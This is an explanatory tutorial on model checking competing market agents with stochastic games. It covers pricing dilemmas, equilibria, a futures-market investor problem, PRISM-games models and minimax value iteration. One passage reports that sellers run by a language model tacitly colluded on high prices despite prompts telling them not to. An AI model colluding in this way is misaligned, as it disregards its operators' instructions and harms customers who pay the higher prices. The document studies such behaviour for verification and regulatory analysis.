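# Model checking of competing agents in markets: stochastic games, guaranteed profits and reachable equilibria

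## What does it mean to verify agents that compete in a market?

Model checking is a method for finding out whether a system can behave in a way it should not. An engineer writes a formal model of the system and states precisely what property it should have. A program, the model checker, then examines every behaviour the model allows and reports whether the property holds. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) recall in *Model Checking* that the idea got a cool reception in the early 1980s. Hardware companies now use it routinely.

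Model checking also applies to markets in which programs set prices, place bids or invest money, because these markets are systems with rules. Unlike a circuit, whose designer controls every part, a market has no one who controls all the agents. Each agent acts for its own owner, and what it can achieve depends on what the others do. A checker therefore needs both the rules of the market and each agent's goal. It computes which outcomes the agents can bring about and which of those are stable, meaning that no agent would do better if it alone changed its strategy.

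The vocabulary for this comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. One small pricing game is enough to introduce most of it.

### Two sellers, two prices

A game has players, a set of actions for each player, and payoffs, which are numbers measuring how good each combination of actions is for each player. Here the players are two sellers of similar goods, each can set a high price or a low price, and the payoffs are profits. The sellers choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choice, and play only once. Each cell of the table gives seller A's profit and then seller B's.

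| | B charges high | B charges low |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges high** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A charges low** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

A seller who charges low against a high-priced rival takes most of the customers and earns 8, which leaves the rival with 1.

A strategy is a player's rule for choosing actions. In a pure strategy the player chooses one action with certainty, while in a mixed strategy the player chooses at random, with a set probability for each action. Mixing is useful when an opponent could exploit a predictable choice. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) uses rock-paper-scissors as its example. A player who always chooses rock loses to anyone who notices, while a player who chooses each action with probability 1/3 breaks even on average against any opponent. That average, with each payoff weighted by its probability,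 is the expected payoff.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. The only one in the table is "both low", where a seller who raises its price alone drops from 3 to 1. If both charge high, either seller can switch to the low price and earn 8 instead of 6. If one charges high and the other low, the high-priced seller can earn 3 instead of 1 by matching the rival's price.

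Mixed strategies do not add another equilibrium. Suppose the rival charges high with probability *q*. The high price then earns 6*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 5*q* in expectation, and the low price earns 8*q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 3 + 5*q*. The low price earns 2 more whatever *q* is, so putting any probability on the high price lowers a seller's expected profit. When the sellers play once, "both low" is therefore the only equilibrium, even though both sellers would earn twice as much if both charged high.

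This is the structure of the prisoner's dilemma. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2026), a doctoral thesis on computing equilibria, introduces the topic with a version in which two prisoners serve one year each if both deny a crime. Each prisoner shortens his own sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, they serve five years each.

The low price is the competitive price in this market, the one sellers charge when each does the best it can against the other and there are no later rounds to consider. A market with only two prices is crude. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) describes the standard one-shot pricing game, in which any number of sellers choose from a grid of prices between 0 and 1. Costs are zero, and the cheapest seller takes all the customers and earns its price. Sellers that tie for the lowest price split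 the payoff. The incentive to undercut is stronger in this game. If two sellers both charge 0.8, each earns 0.4, but either could earn 0.7 by lowering its price to 0.7. On a grid with steps of 0.1, undercutting a shared price remains profitable until that price falls to 0.2.

Real sellers meet repeatedly, which makes tacit collusion possible. Without any agreement, sellers keep prices above the competitive level because each expects the others to react if it undercuts them. This cannot happen in the one-shot game, which has no later round for a reaction. Finding out whether repetition can make the high price stable requires analysing a repeated game instead. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper on pricing by language models, notes that the world's major economies penalise explicit deals between sellers but largely permit tacit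 collusion, though it may do just as much harm. One main reason is that regulators have thought human managers could hardly sustain it without talking to each other.

### States, chance and reachability

The one-shot game does not model time, so a modeller adds states. A state is a complete description of the market at one moment, such as last month's prices and the number of firms. The players' actions move the market from one state to the next, and chance may also affect the next state. Parker (2023), in *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking*, credits the mathematician Shapley with introducing these stochastic games in the 1950s. A strategy must now give an action, or a probability for each action, after every history of play.

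Suppose that in every month in which both sellers charge the high price, a third firm enters the market with probability 0.1, and that otherwise no firm enters. The entry of the third firm is a chance move. A checker can determine whether play ever reaches a state with three firms, and with what probability. This is a reachability question, the most basic kind a checker handles. If both sellers keep charging high, the third firm enters within a year with probability 1 − 0.9¹², about 72 per cent, and eventually with probability 1. If seller A charges low every month, the probability is zero whatever B does, so A can prevent entry alone, though entry can happen only if B charges high too.

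Ordinary model checking distinguishes what is possible (it happens in at least one future) from what is inevitable (it happens in all of them). With several players, many cases fall between the two. Entry here is possible but not inevitable, and particular players decide whether it happens.

States and actions can also carry rewards, which a checker can add up. While both sellers charge high prices, each earns 6 a month. The newcomer takes ten months to arrive on average, so each seller's expected reward until then is 60. Questions about profit are usually about the expected reward collected until play reaches some set of states. *Verification with Stochastic Games* (Parker, 2020) presents a model of a futures market in which two investors decide when to invest, the market decides whether to bar them, and share values move by chance. The checker computes the largest expected joint profit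 that the investors can guarantee by the time both have cashed in, whatever the market does.

### All behaviours or a sample of them

Most people who want to know what pricing programs will do run them and look. Running a model of the system is simulation, and running the real thing is testing. *Introduction to Model Checking* (Katoen, 2013) gives a toy program with an error that both can miss. Three processes share a number *x*. One adds 1 whenever *x* is below 200, another subtracts 1 whenever *x* is above 0, and the third resets *x* to 0 whenever it equals 200. *x* can become −1, even though these rules seem to keep it between 0 and 200. This happens if *x* is 200 and the subtracting process confirms that *x* is above 0, but the resetting process sets *x* to 0 before the subtraction takes place.

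A thousand random runs might never produce that order of steps. A checker visits every state the model can reach, so it will find the fault and print the steps that lead to it as a counterexample. For a market, the counterexample would be a sequence of prices or bids. In the 2023 overview, Parker describes a case close to a market, a protocol for managing energy demand. This sort of analysis exposed a weakness in the protocol that appears when some participants behave selfishly, and a simple incentive scheme helped to repair it.

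Sampling is limited for pricing agents, partly because the number of possible histories grows so fast. Two sellers with two prices each can produce four outcomes a month, and so more than a million different histories in ten months. Runs can also be slow. For sellers built on language models, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that one game of 1,000 periods takes roughly 48 to 72 hours. At that rate, someone running games one after another would finish ten to fifteen a month. A checker avoids the growth in histories when it can work with states instead. If only last month's prices affect the future, the two-seller game has four states however long it lasts. But the number of states can also grow quickly. With ten sellers and ten prices each, last month's prices alone make ten billion states. Clarke and colleagues call this growth the state explosion problem and regard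 it as the main obstacle in model checking.

Model checking is exhaustive, but its result concerns only the model. Katoen warns that a check is only as good as the model behind it. Sifakis, in his part of the Turing lecture, explains that this caused little trouble for hardware because engineers can generate an exact model of a circuit from its design. Nobody has such a design for a market, so someone has to estimate how customers respond to prices and decide which actions the rivals have. A proof about the resulting model applies to the real market only as far as those choices are right. Testing a deployed agent examines the actual program, including behavior nobody expected, but covers only the situations that the tester thought of. An agent that has learned from data gives no more than what Brice calls statistical satisfaction, since every dataset is a partial view of the world.

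### What agents can guarantee, what is stable, and what they will do

When a system consists of agents with their own goals, model checking covers many behaviours that no sensible agent would produce. In *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020) therefore distinguish ordinary model checking from what they call rational verification, which considers only the runs that can arise when the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium. A property may hold on some of these runs or on all of them. In the one-shot pricing game, for example, both sellers charge the high price in one possible outcome, but not in any equilibrium outcome.

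"What can these agents achieve?" can mean at least three things: how much an agent can guarantee itself in expectation, whatever the others do; whether an equilibrium exists that gives the agents high payoffs; and whether actual agents will play that equilibrium.

The first two have the same answer in the one-shot pricing game, which makes them easy to confuse. A seller can guarantee at least 3 by charging low but only 1 by charging high, and mixing the two does not help, so the guaranteed value is 3. The equilibrium also pays 3. The answers differ in a stag hunt, a game about joint effort. In the version that Kwiatkowska and colleagues work through, one player faces a coalition of two others. Each side can act alone and get a fixed payoff whatever the other does, which is 2 for the single player and 4 for the coalition. If everyone cooperates, the single player gets 6 and the coalition gets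 9. If only the single player cooperates, it gets nothing.

The guaranteed values are 2 and 4, since neither side can count on the other. Yet full cooperation, which yields 6 and 9, is a Nash equilibrium, because neither side gains by abandoning it. Someone who computed only the guaranteed values might wrongly conclude that the players will get no more than 2 and 4. A regulator worried about high prices could make the same mistake by treating a low guaranteed profit as evidence that sellers cannot sustain a high one.

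The opposite mistake is to treat an equilibrium as a forecast. "Everyone acts alone" is also an equilibrium of the stag hunt, and the definition of equilibrium favours neither outcome. To coordinate on one, the players need matching expectations, which a proof that an equilibrium exists does not give them. Sellers setting prices face the same problem. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* points out that a market with many possible prices has many levels above the competitive one, and that sellers who cannot talk may find it hard to settle on any of these higher prices. Its experiments nonetheless found tacit collusion among sellers run by DeepSeek-R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, even when the prompts told the sellers not to collude. Such evidence about what agents do cannot be computed from the payoffs, because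 they contain no information about how a particular program makes its choices.

When a model has several equilibria, a checker needs a rule for choosing among them, and a common rule is to take the one with the largest sum of payoffs. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) calls this a social-welfare equilibrium. The name suits robots sharing a corridor, but it can be very misleading in a pricing model, because the sum covers only the players in the model and customers are usually not among them. Moving from "both low" to "both high" raises the sellers' joint profit from 6 to 12. If the same customers keep buying the same goods and the sellers' costs don't change, those customers pay all of the extra 6. Any customers who stop buying because of the higher price also lose out.

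## How is a market turned into a game that a computer can check?

Customers pay for the sellers' extra profit in the pricing game, but no checker could detect this from the table, which contains only the sellers' earnings. Before any checking starts, the person who writes the model decides who counts as a player, what each player can do and see, what happens by chance, and whose gains the program adds up. The formal definition of a game is a convenient list of these decisions because it has a separate part for nearly every one.

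### The parts of the definition

Kwiatkowska and colleagues define a concurrent stochastic game, in which players move at the same time, as having the parts below. The examples come from the two-seller market that a third firm may enter.

- A finite set *N* of players. Here these are sellers A and B.
- A finite set *S* of states, one or more of them initial. Two states will do here, "two firms" and "three firms".
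- A finite set of actions for each player, plus an idle action for a player with nothing to choose.
- An action assignment Δ, which lists the actions available in each state. Both sellers can always charge high or low. In a richer model, a seller that had run out of stock could only idle.
- A transition function δ. For each state and each combination of actions, it gives the probability of every possible next state. From "two firms", the pair (high, high) leads to "three firms" with probability 0.1 and back to "two firms" with probability 0.9.
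- A set *AP* of labels, and a function *L* that attaches them to states. A label such as "entered" lets the modeller ask about a whole group of states by name.

In each state, every player picks an available action without seeing what the others pick. The game then moves to a random next state with the probabilities in δ, and the players choose again.

The game also has rewards. An action reward depends on the state and the actions all players choose there, such as the 8 that a seller earns by undercutting a high-priced rival. A state reward depends only on the state. Rent would be a negative state reward, since a seller pays it regardless of what anyone charges.

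Once every player has a strategy, only chance is left, and each history has a definite probability. If A picks action *a* and B picks action *b* in state *s*, the step to state *s*′ contributes the factor

(A's probability of *a*) × (B's probability of *b*) × δ(*s*, (*a*, *b*))(*s*′),

and the probability of a history is the product of these factors over all its steps. If both sellers toss a fair coin every month, the probability that they both charge high in the first month and the third firm enters at once is ½ × ½ × 0.1, or 0.025. An expected reward is an average over histories with these weights.

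Turn-based games and Markov decision processes are special cases of concurrent games. In a turn-based game, only one player has a choice in each state. In a Markov decision process, that player is the same in every state, so a single decision-maker faces only chance. A method that solves concurrent games therefore also solves the other two, though it usually takes more computation.

Letting players who really act at the same time take turns would reduce the computation, but it would also let the second mover see the first mover's choice. In rock-paper-scissors, the second mover would then win every round.

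### A market with one investor

The futures market is small enough to build in full. McIver and Morgan, in *Results on the quantitative mu-calculus qMu*, use it as the worked example for a logic about games with chance. An investor may reserve a fixed block of shares on the first day of any month. The shares arrive exactly one month later, and the investor sells them for whatever they are worth that day. The only problem is when to reserve. These are the rules:

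- The share value *v* is a whole number of dollars from 0 to 10. Each month it rises by $1 with probability *p* and otherwise falls by $1, within those limits.
- The probability *p* also moves, by 0.1 a month. When the shares are below $5, *p* rises with probability 2/3 and falls with probability 1/3. Above $5 it is the other way round, and at exactly $5 both directions are equally likely.
- A cap *c* limits the share value. It starts at $10 and drops by $1 with probability ½ each month, because the company is in slow decline.
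- The market can bar the investor from reserving in a given month, but never in two consecutive months and never in the first.
- An investor who never reserves earns nothing.

The cap makes the problem hard. McIver and Morgan point out that without it the investor could wait as long as necessary until the shares stood at $9 or more and *p* had reached 1. A reservation at that moment would bring in $10 for certain. With the cap, waiting can reduce what the investor receives, because the cap falls to zero after twenty months on average, and by then the shares are worthless.

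The game treats the market as a player that tries to make the investor's return as small as possible. This gives the worst case, even if real exchanges don't behave this way. Any return the investor can guarantee against this player is also guaranteed against any other pattern of bars.

A state records *v*, *p* and *c*, whether the investor holds a reservation, and whether a bar is in force. Suppose the share value *v* is $5, *p* is 0.5 and the cap *c* is $10. After one month, *v* is $6 or $4, *p* is 0.6 or 0.4, and *c* is $10 or $9. The two outcomes for each variable are equally likely and the three changes are independent, so δ gives each of the eight combinations a probability of 1/8.

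The value of the game then follows from one equation. Write *W*(*s*) for the most that the investor can guarantee in expectation from state *s*, at the start of a month in which no bar applies. Write E for the average over a month's chance events, *s*′ for the state one month later and *s*″ for the state two months later. Then

*W*(*s*) = max { E[*v* next month], E[ min( *W*(*s*′), E[*W*(*s*″)] ) ] }.

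The first term is what the investor gets by reserving now, and the second is what the investor gets by waiting. After a month, the market either allows a free choice, worth *W*(*s*′), or bars the investor, whichever is worse for the investor. If it bars the investor, another month passes and the market cannot bar again, so the investor then has a free choice worth *W*(*s*″).

*W* appears on both sides of the equation, so its value can't be read off directly. A program can find it by value iteration, which starts with *W* = 0 everywhere and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. The first round gives the return of an investor who has to reserve immediately, and each later round lets the investor wait longer. *Calculation of expected maturity value for Futures Market probabilistic game*, a Mathematica notebook, stores one number for each of the 1,331 combinations of *v*, *p* and *c* and updates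 them all until they stop changing.

### The same market in PRISM's language

Few modellers want to derive an equation by hand for every new market. PRISM is a model checker for systems with chance, and PRISM-games is its extension for games with several players. Both read a text file that describes the game and build the states themselves. The PRISM file for the concurrent version of the investor's problem contains commands like these, shown here without their conditions on timing:

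```
[invest]   i=0  -> (i'=1);   // investor: reserve the shares
[noinvest] i=0  -> (i'=0);   // investor: wait
[bar]      b=0  -> (b'=1);   // market: impose a bar this month
[nobar]    true -> (b'=0);   // market: leave the investor free
```

Every command has an action name in square brackets, then a guard, an arrow and an update. The guard is a condition that must hold before a player can take the action. The update sets the new values of variables, which are marked with a prime. For example, a player can take the action `bar` only if `b` is 0, meaning there was no bar last month, and taking it sets `b` to 1. This guard alone enforces the rule against barring two months in a row. The file also starts `b` at 1, even though no bar has happened yet, so that no player can bar in the first month.

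Chance enters through updates with probabilities. The share value changes as follows, with `p` counting tenths:

```
[] m=1 -> p/10     : (v'=min(v+1,c))          // a rise, up to the cap
        + (1-p/10) : (v'=min(max(v-1,0),c));  // a fall, not below zero
```

The empty brackets show that no player controls this step, and the guard `m=1` restricts it to the second half of the month, after the players have moved. A reward line pays the investor `v` when they cash in. The investor pays nothing for the shares in this model, so the "profit" in the file is the sale price.

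Commands are grouped into modules, and the modeller assigns modules to players at the top of the file. A module that no player owns, such as the one for the share value, must leave no choices open. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues explain in *PRISM-games 3.0* that simultaneous moves required a change to the language. In ordinary PRISM files, modules move together when their commands have the same action name. Players in a concurrent game move together even when they choose different actions, so a command can now list one action per player and applies only when the players choose that combination.

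The PRISM case study reports that an older version of the file gives a model with 6,688 states, which the program builds in 0.169 seconds. This number can be reconstructed as 11 × 8 × 76. There are 11 values of *p*, and three yes-or-no variables (the half of the month, the reservation and the bar) have 8 combined settings. The share value and the cap form 76 pairs, not the 121 that eleven values of each would allow, because the value can exceed the cap by at most $1. A comment in the turn-based PRISM file notes that this excess occurs because both change at the same instant.

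This older file declares the model as a Markov decision process, although two parties make choices in it. At the time, PRISM could only maximise over all the choices in a model or minimise over all of them. If both parties maximise, the market never bars anyone, and if both minimise, the investor never reserves and earns zero. The game requires the investor to maximise and the market to minimise. McIver and Morgan therefore exported PRISM's transition probabilities to another program that did this, and its results matched those from Mathematica. PRISM-games makes this workaround unnecessary.

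Does it matter whether the investor and the market move in turn or together? Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues tried both in *Automated Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* and found that simultaneous moves gain a lone investor nothing. The market has the same information as the investor, so it can work out when reserving is best without watching. (With two competing investors the order does matter, since the market may not know which of them to bar.)

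### What the investor can earn

The table shows expected sale prices in dollars when *p* starts at 0.5 and the cap at 10. McIver and Morgan use "seat-of-the-pants" for the plausible rule of waiting until the rising share value meets the falling cap and then reserving. The last two columns, from the PRISM case study, are for a market that imposes bars at random instead of a hostile one.

| Starting value | Reserve at once | Best strategy, hostile market | Seat-of-the-pants rule, hostile market | Best strategy, no bars | Best strategy, a bar whenever the rules allow |
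|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 4.16 | 3.68 | 4.57 | 4.34 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 4.88 | 4.17 | 5.22 | 5.04 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 5.52 | 4.17 | 5.80 | 5.64 |
| 6 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 4.16 | 6.22 | 6.05 |
| 7 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 4.65 | 7.02 | 7.00 |
| 8 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 5.61 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| 10 | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

From a starting value of $5, the best strategy guarantees 5.52 and the rule of thumb only 4.17, about a quarter less. From $10 both strategies reserve immediately because the value equals the cap, and both give 9.50, since the shares will then be worth 10 or 9 with equal probability. The rule does worst from the middle of the range upwards. At $8, an investor following it waits for the last two dollars and gets 5.61 on average, whereas reserving immediately would have given 8.00. The rule also earns slightly less from $6 than from $4 (4.16 against 4.29), probably because *p* tends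 to fall when the shares are above $5, so the value drifts away from the cap while the investor waits for them to meet.

McIver and Morgan also give the best strategy as a rule that an investor could use. The investor reserves exactly when the expected share value in one month (the table's second column) is at least the value of the whole game from this point (the third column), and otherwise waits. At $5 the expected share value is 5.00 and the game is worth 5.52, so the investor waits. At $6 both numbers are 6.00, so the investor reserves. Using the rule requires the value of the game in every state that might come up, which the program computes.

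When bars are random, the investor is the only decision-maker left, so the model is a Markov decision process that PRISM can solve directly. The investor does better than against a hostile market, which limits the investor to between $5 and $5.52. A market that imposes a bar at every opportunity leaves the investor with $5.64, because it bars every other month and the investor can plan around that. A hostile market can save its bar for the month in which it hurts the investor most.

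At $6, an investor should also act differently in the two markets. The investor should reserve if the market is hostile, but wait if bars are random, because the value is then above $6 whatever their probability. Using the worst-case strategy against an indifferent market at $6 would mean giving up between 5 and 22 cents.

Changing the goal can alter the advice just as much, even when the market's rules stay the same. McIver and Morgan consider a client who wants shares worth at least $6 and doesn't care about any value above that. The investor then maximises a probability instead of an expected price. It is best to reserve at $5 but, surprisingly, to wait at $6. If the shares rise to $7 before the investor reserves, even a fall in the following month leaves them at $6.

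The PRISM file for the concurrent version has four such payment schemes. In one that favours late sales, a sale halfway through a twelve-month game can bring 1.5 times the share value. Each scheme takes one line, so it is easy to try several and check whether a conclusion holds under each.

### Sellers who set prices

Price competition fits the same definition. The players are the sellers, and each seller's actions are the prices on a finite grid. The state is the combination of prices that the sellers charged last month. Unless the modeller adds chance events, the transition function makes the prices chosen now the next state. Each seller's reward is its profit, which is the number of units it sells times the difference between its price and its unit cost.

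The number of units has to come from a model of customers. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, set learning programs against each other in a standard model of repeated price competition. An earlier version of the paper by Calvano and colleagues specifies logit demand and a constant cost per unit. In the logit model, customers lean towards the better offer without all rushing to it. With two equally good products, seller A's share of the customers is

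e^((*g* − *price A*)/*μ*) ÷ ( e^((*g* − *price A*)/*μ*) + e^((*g* − *price B*)/*μ*) + 1 ).

Here *g* is how much customers value the product, *μ* is small when they react strongly to price differences, and the 1 stands for the option of buying nothing.

To see how this turns into a game, take 1,000 customers, *g* = 2, *μ* = 0.25, a unit cost of 1, and just two prices, 1.50 and 1.75. If both sellers charge 1.50, each sells 468 units and earns 234. If A charges 1.50 and B charges 1.75, A sells 665 units and B sells 245. All four cases, with A's profit first, look like this:

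| | B charges 1.75 | B charges 1.50 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges 1.75** | 317, 317 | 184, 333 |
| **A charges 1.50** | 333, 184 | 234, 234 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, with 1.50 as the competitive price. But the temptation to undercut is much weaker relative to profit. Undercutting adds 16 to a profit of 317, compared with 2 to a profit of 6 in the first pricing table. Two models with the same structure can differ in how easily a threat of retaliation would deter undercutting, so the demand figures need to be chosen as carefully as the rules.

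In PRISM-games the model takes a few lines. A rock-paper-scissors example from PRISM supplies the pattern, since there too the payoff depends on a pair of simultaneous choices. With the simpler profits of the first pricing table, the two-seller game becomes:

```
csg
player p1 sellerA endplayer
player p2 sellerB endplayer

module sellerA
  lastA : [0..1] init 0;       // 0 = low price, 1 = high price
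  [highA] true -> (lastA'=1);
  [lowA]  true -> (lastA'=0);
endmodule

module sellerB = sellerA [lastA=lastB, highA=highB, lowA=lowB] endmodule

rewards "profitA"
  [highA,highB] true : 6;
  [highA,lowB]  true : 1;
  [lowA,highB]  true : 8;
  [lowA,lowB]   true : 3;
endrewards
```

The first line declares a concurrent stochastic game. Seller B is a copy of seller A with new names, and a second reward block would give B's profit. To let a third firm enter, the modeller would add a module with a variable for the number of firms and one command for the pair `[highA,highB]`, whose two outcomes have probabilities 0.1 and 0.9.

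The game's state includes last month's prices so that a seller can react to them. Without them, a seller that always made the same choice in the same state could not punish a rival for undercutting. Last month's prices don't affect anyone's profit this month or change the profit a seller can guarantee, which remains 3 a month.

The modeller also has to decide how long the market lasts. If two sellers earn something every month for ever, both have infinite total profit, so no strategy looks better than any other. The modeller can fix the number of months, as in the concurrent futures file, or give the market a small probability of closing each month. At 5 per cent a month, it would last twenty months on average. The choice affects the results, because a seller who knows that this month is the last has no retaliation to fear.

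### What the model leaves out

Real prices are close to continuous, but the definition needs finitely many actions, so prices must be restricted to a grid. How much this distorts the result depends on the question. In the one-shot game where the cheapest seller takes every customer, undercutting a shared price stops being profitable once that price falls to 0.2 if prices move in steps of 0.1, or to 0.02 if they move in steps of 0.01. The small profit at the coarse grid's equilibrium is therefore an artifact of the grid. Anyone who reports prices above the competitive level should repeat the calculation with finer steps, even though this makes the model larger.

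A more serious problem is that players cannot have private information. A strategy can use the entire history, including every state, so all players know everything in the model. If the modeller puts a seller's costs or stock into the state, its rivals see them too. In the futures market, both sides know the exact probability *p* that the shares will rise, which no real investor knows. An investor who had to estimate *p* from past share values, against a market that knew it, could guarantee at most the 5.52 in the table and probably less. In *Automated Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, Kwiatkowska and colleagues list strategies based on partial observation as future work.

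The set of players is also fixed from the start. A modeller can allow for new firms by including them as players who idle until they enter, or by treating entry as a chance event, as with the third firm. But each possible entrant can be in or out, which doubles the number of states, so ten entrants multiply it by 1,024. A firm that the modeller didn't think of can never enter. The probabilities in δ are fixed from the start too, and they have to be exact numbers even when nobody knows them.

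The definition allows strategies to depend on the whole history, but the simplest computation finds only one choice, or one set of probabilities, for each state. McIver and Morgan prove that, in their games, these memoryless strategies can guarantee as much as strategies with memory if the number of states is finite. For example, an investor could decide to reserve once the shares have fallen five months in a row, but remembering the streak would not raise the guaranteed return. With a deadline, the best action may depend on how many months are left, so the concurrent PRISM file includes a month counter in the state.

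Sellers who rely on retaliation need a game with more states. Suppose that seller B wants to answer any undercutting with three months of low prices and then go back to the high price. Last month's prices are (low, low) after one, two or three months of this, so seller B cannot tell from the state alone when to stop. The modeller can add a countdown from 3 to 0 for each seller, which turns 4 states into 64, or keep a longer record of prices. With ten prices and two sellers, a one-month record gives 100 states and a two-month record gives 10,000. A finer price grid is sometimes enough instead, because sellers can use intermediate prices to mark how far they have got in returning to the high price.

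This matters in practice for trained pricing programs. Calvano and colleagues found that their programs kept prices high through a limited phase of punishment followed by a gradual return to cooperation. In a model with two prices and one month of memory, no memoryless strategy has this form, so a checker that considered only memoryless strategies would miss the behaviour.

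## What profit can an agent guarantee whatever the others do?

A guaranteed profit has to hold even against rivals who don't care about their own profit, so threats and promises can't help secure it. A threat of three months of low prices, for example, works only on a rival who wants to protect its profit. This makes the guaranteed value easier to compute than an equilibrium. The analyst only has to state which players are trying to secure the profit, and the checker treats everyone else as an opponent.

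### Asking for a guarantee

PRISM-games takes its questions in a logic called rPATL, short for probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic with rewards. For a futures market with two investors, PRISM lists this query:

```
<<investor1>> R{"profit1"}max=? [ Fc "cashed_in1" ]
```

This formula gives the greatest expected profit that investor 1 can guarantee by the time it cashes in, whatever investor 2 and the market do. The double angle brackets hold the coalition, the players whose strategies the checker may choose. `R` stands for expected reward, `"profit1"` names the reward lines to add up, and `F` means "until play reaches a state with the given label".

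The small `c` sets how a play is scored if investor 1 never cashes in. *PRISM-games*, by Chen, Forejt and colleagues, allows a score of zero, infinity or the reward accumulated. Infinity would be absurd here, because an investor could then make an unlimited profit by never cashing in.

Small changes to the query let an analyst ask other questions. Replacing `max=?` with `>=10` gives a yes-or-no answer. Replacing `R` with `P` makes the checker compute a probability, such as the greatest probability with which investor 1 can guarantee a share value above $5. With `<<investor1,market>>`, the market helps investor 1 instead of opposing it. Queries can also be nested, for example to ask how likely the market is to push investor 1 into a state where the investor can no longer guarantee $3.

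The exact meaning rests on two quantifiers. A coalition *C* can guarantee an expected reward of at least *x* from state *s* if

there is a strategy for *C* such that, for all strategies of the other players, the expected reward from *s* is at least *x*.

*C* needs a single strategy that works against everything the others might do, as if they had read it before choosing their own. They know the probabilities in it, but they don't see which action *C* has drawn until everyone has moved.

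When the brackets contain no players or all of them, the query reduces to ordinary model checking. PRISM's *Property Specification* uses `<<>>` for a property that is inevitable, meaning it holds whatever strategies the players choose. With every player in the brackets, the property only has to be possible.

### One simultaneous choice

Suppose that investor 1 and a rival must each sell in month 1 or month 2. If investor 1 sells alone, it earns 4 in month 1 or 5 in month 2. If both sell in the same month, it earns only 2 in month 1 or 3 in month 2. The table gives investor 1's profit.

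| | Rival sells in month 1 | Rival sells in month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Investor 1 sells in month 1** | 2 | 4 |
| **Investor 1 sells in month 2** | 5 | 3 |

This is a matrix game. One player wants the number to be large and the other wants it small, so each cell needs only one number, and the rival's own profit doesn't appear.

A rival who knows investor 1's month will choose the same one. Investor 1 then gets 2 in month 1 or 3 in month 2, so the most it can guarantee with a known choice is 3, by choosing month 2. If it instead picks the month by tossing a fair coin, it expects ½ × 2 + ½ × 5 = 3.5 against a rival who sells in month 1, and ½ × 4 + ½ × 3 = 3.5 against one who sells in month 2. This holds even if the rival knows about the coin, as long as it can't see how the coin lands.

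To find out whether some other mix does better, write *x*₁ and *x*₂ for the probabilities of selling in month 1 and month 2, and *v* for the amount guaranteed. The problem is then to maximise *v* subject to

- 2*x*₁ + 5*x*₂ ≥ *v* (the rival sells in month 1),
- 4*x*₁ + 3*x*₂ ≥ *v* (the rival sells in month 2),
- *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 1, with neither probability below zero.

This is a linear program, which standard software solves routinely. It needs only one constraint for each of the rival's actions, because if the rival mixes too, investor 1 gets an average of the two left-hand sides, which can't be below *v* when both are at least *v*. The fair coin is the best mix here because selling in month 1 more often lowers the first left-hand side below 3.5, and selling in month 1 less often lowers the second. For a larger matrix with entries *z*ᵢⱼ, the program likewise maximises *v* subject to *x*₁*z*₁ⱼ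 + … + *x*ₗ*z*ₗⱼ ≥ *v* for every column *j*.

The rival can solve a corresponding program, choosing probabilities *y*₁ and *y*₂ to minimize investor 1's best expected result. In the solution, the rival sells in month 1 with probability ¼ and in month 2 with probability ¾. Investor 1 then expects 4 − 2 × ¼ = 3.5 from selling in month 1 and 3 + 2 × ¼ = 3.5 from selling in month 2.

The two programs give the same number because of the minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928. Every matrix game has a value *v* such that one player has a strategy that secures at least *v* whatever the other does, and the other has a strategy that concedes at most *v*. Here *v* is 3.5, so no strategy for investor 1 can guarantee more.

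The value also depends on what each side knows about the other's choice. If investor 1 had to announce its month first, it would get 3. If the rival had to announce first, it would name month 2, and investor 1 would sell in month 1 and get 4. When both choose simultaneously, the value is between 3 and 4.

### From one choice to a whole game

A real query involves many months and more than two players. The checker first groups the players into two sides, the coalition in the brackets and everyone else. Each side then acts as a single player that picks an action for each of its members. In the query about investor 1, investor 2 and the market therefore share a plan and even their random draws.

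The checker then works out the value of every state by value iteration, as in the lone investor's problem. Let *V*ₖ(*s*) be the most that the coalition can guarantee from state *s* in *k* rounds. *V*₀ is zero everywhere, and states that satisfy the goal stay at zero because nothing more counts after that. For any other state, *V*ₖ₊₁(*s*) is the value of a matrix game with one row for each action *a*ᵢ of the coalition and one column for each action *b*ⱼ of the opponents. Its entries are

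*z*ᵢⱼ = reward in *s* for (*a*ᵢ, *b*ⱼ) + Σ δ(*s*, (*a*ᵢ, *b*ⱼ))(*s*′) × *V*ₖ(*s*′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states *s*′. Each entry is therefore what the coalition earns now plus the average value of wherever the game goes next.

The small example fits this scheme if each player decides in month 1 whether to sell or wait. The 2 and the 4 are immediate rewards. The 5 is the value of a later state where the rival has already sold, and the 3 is the value of a state where both still hold shares and must sell together. If a lone sale in month 2 brought 6 or 4 with equal probability, the entry would still be 5, the average.

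Now put one more month in front, in which selling alone earns 3 and selling together earns 1. The values already computed go into the new matrix:

| | Rival sells | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Investor 1 sells** | 1 | 3 |
| **Investor 1 waits** | 5 | 3.5 |

Waiting is better in both columns, so investor 1 waits with probability 1 and the value stays at 3.5. The investor needs to randomise only in states where a predictable choice would reduce the profit it can guarantee.

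When the game has a deadline, the result is exact after as many rounds as the deadline allows. Without a deadline, the values approach the true ones, and the checker stops once they barely change, although this does not prove that they are close to the true values. The whole game also has a definite value, meaning that the most a coalition can guarantee equals the least to which the remaining players can hold it.

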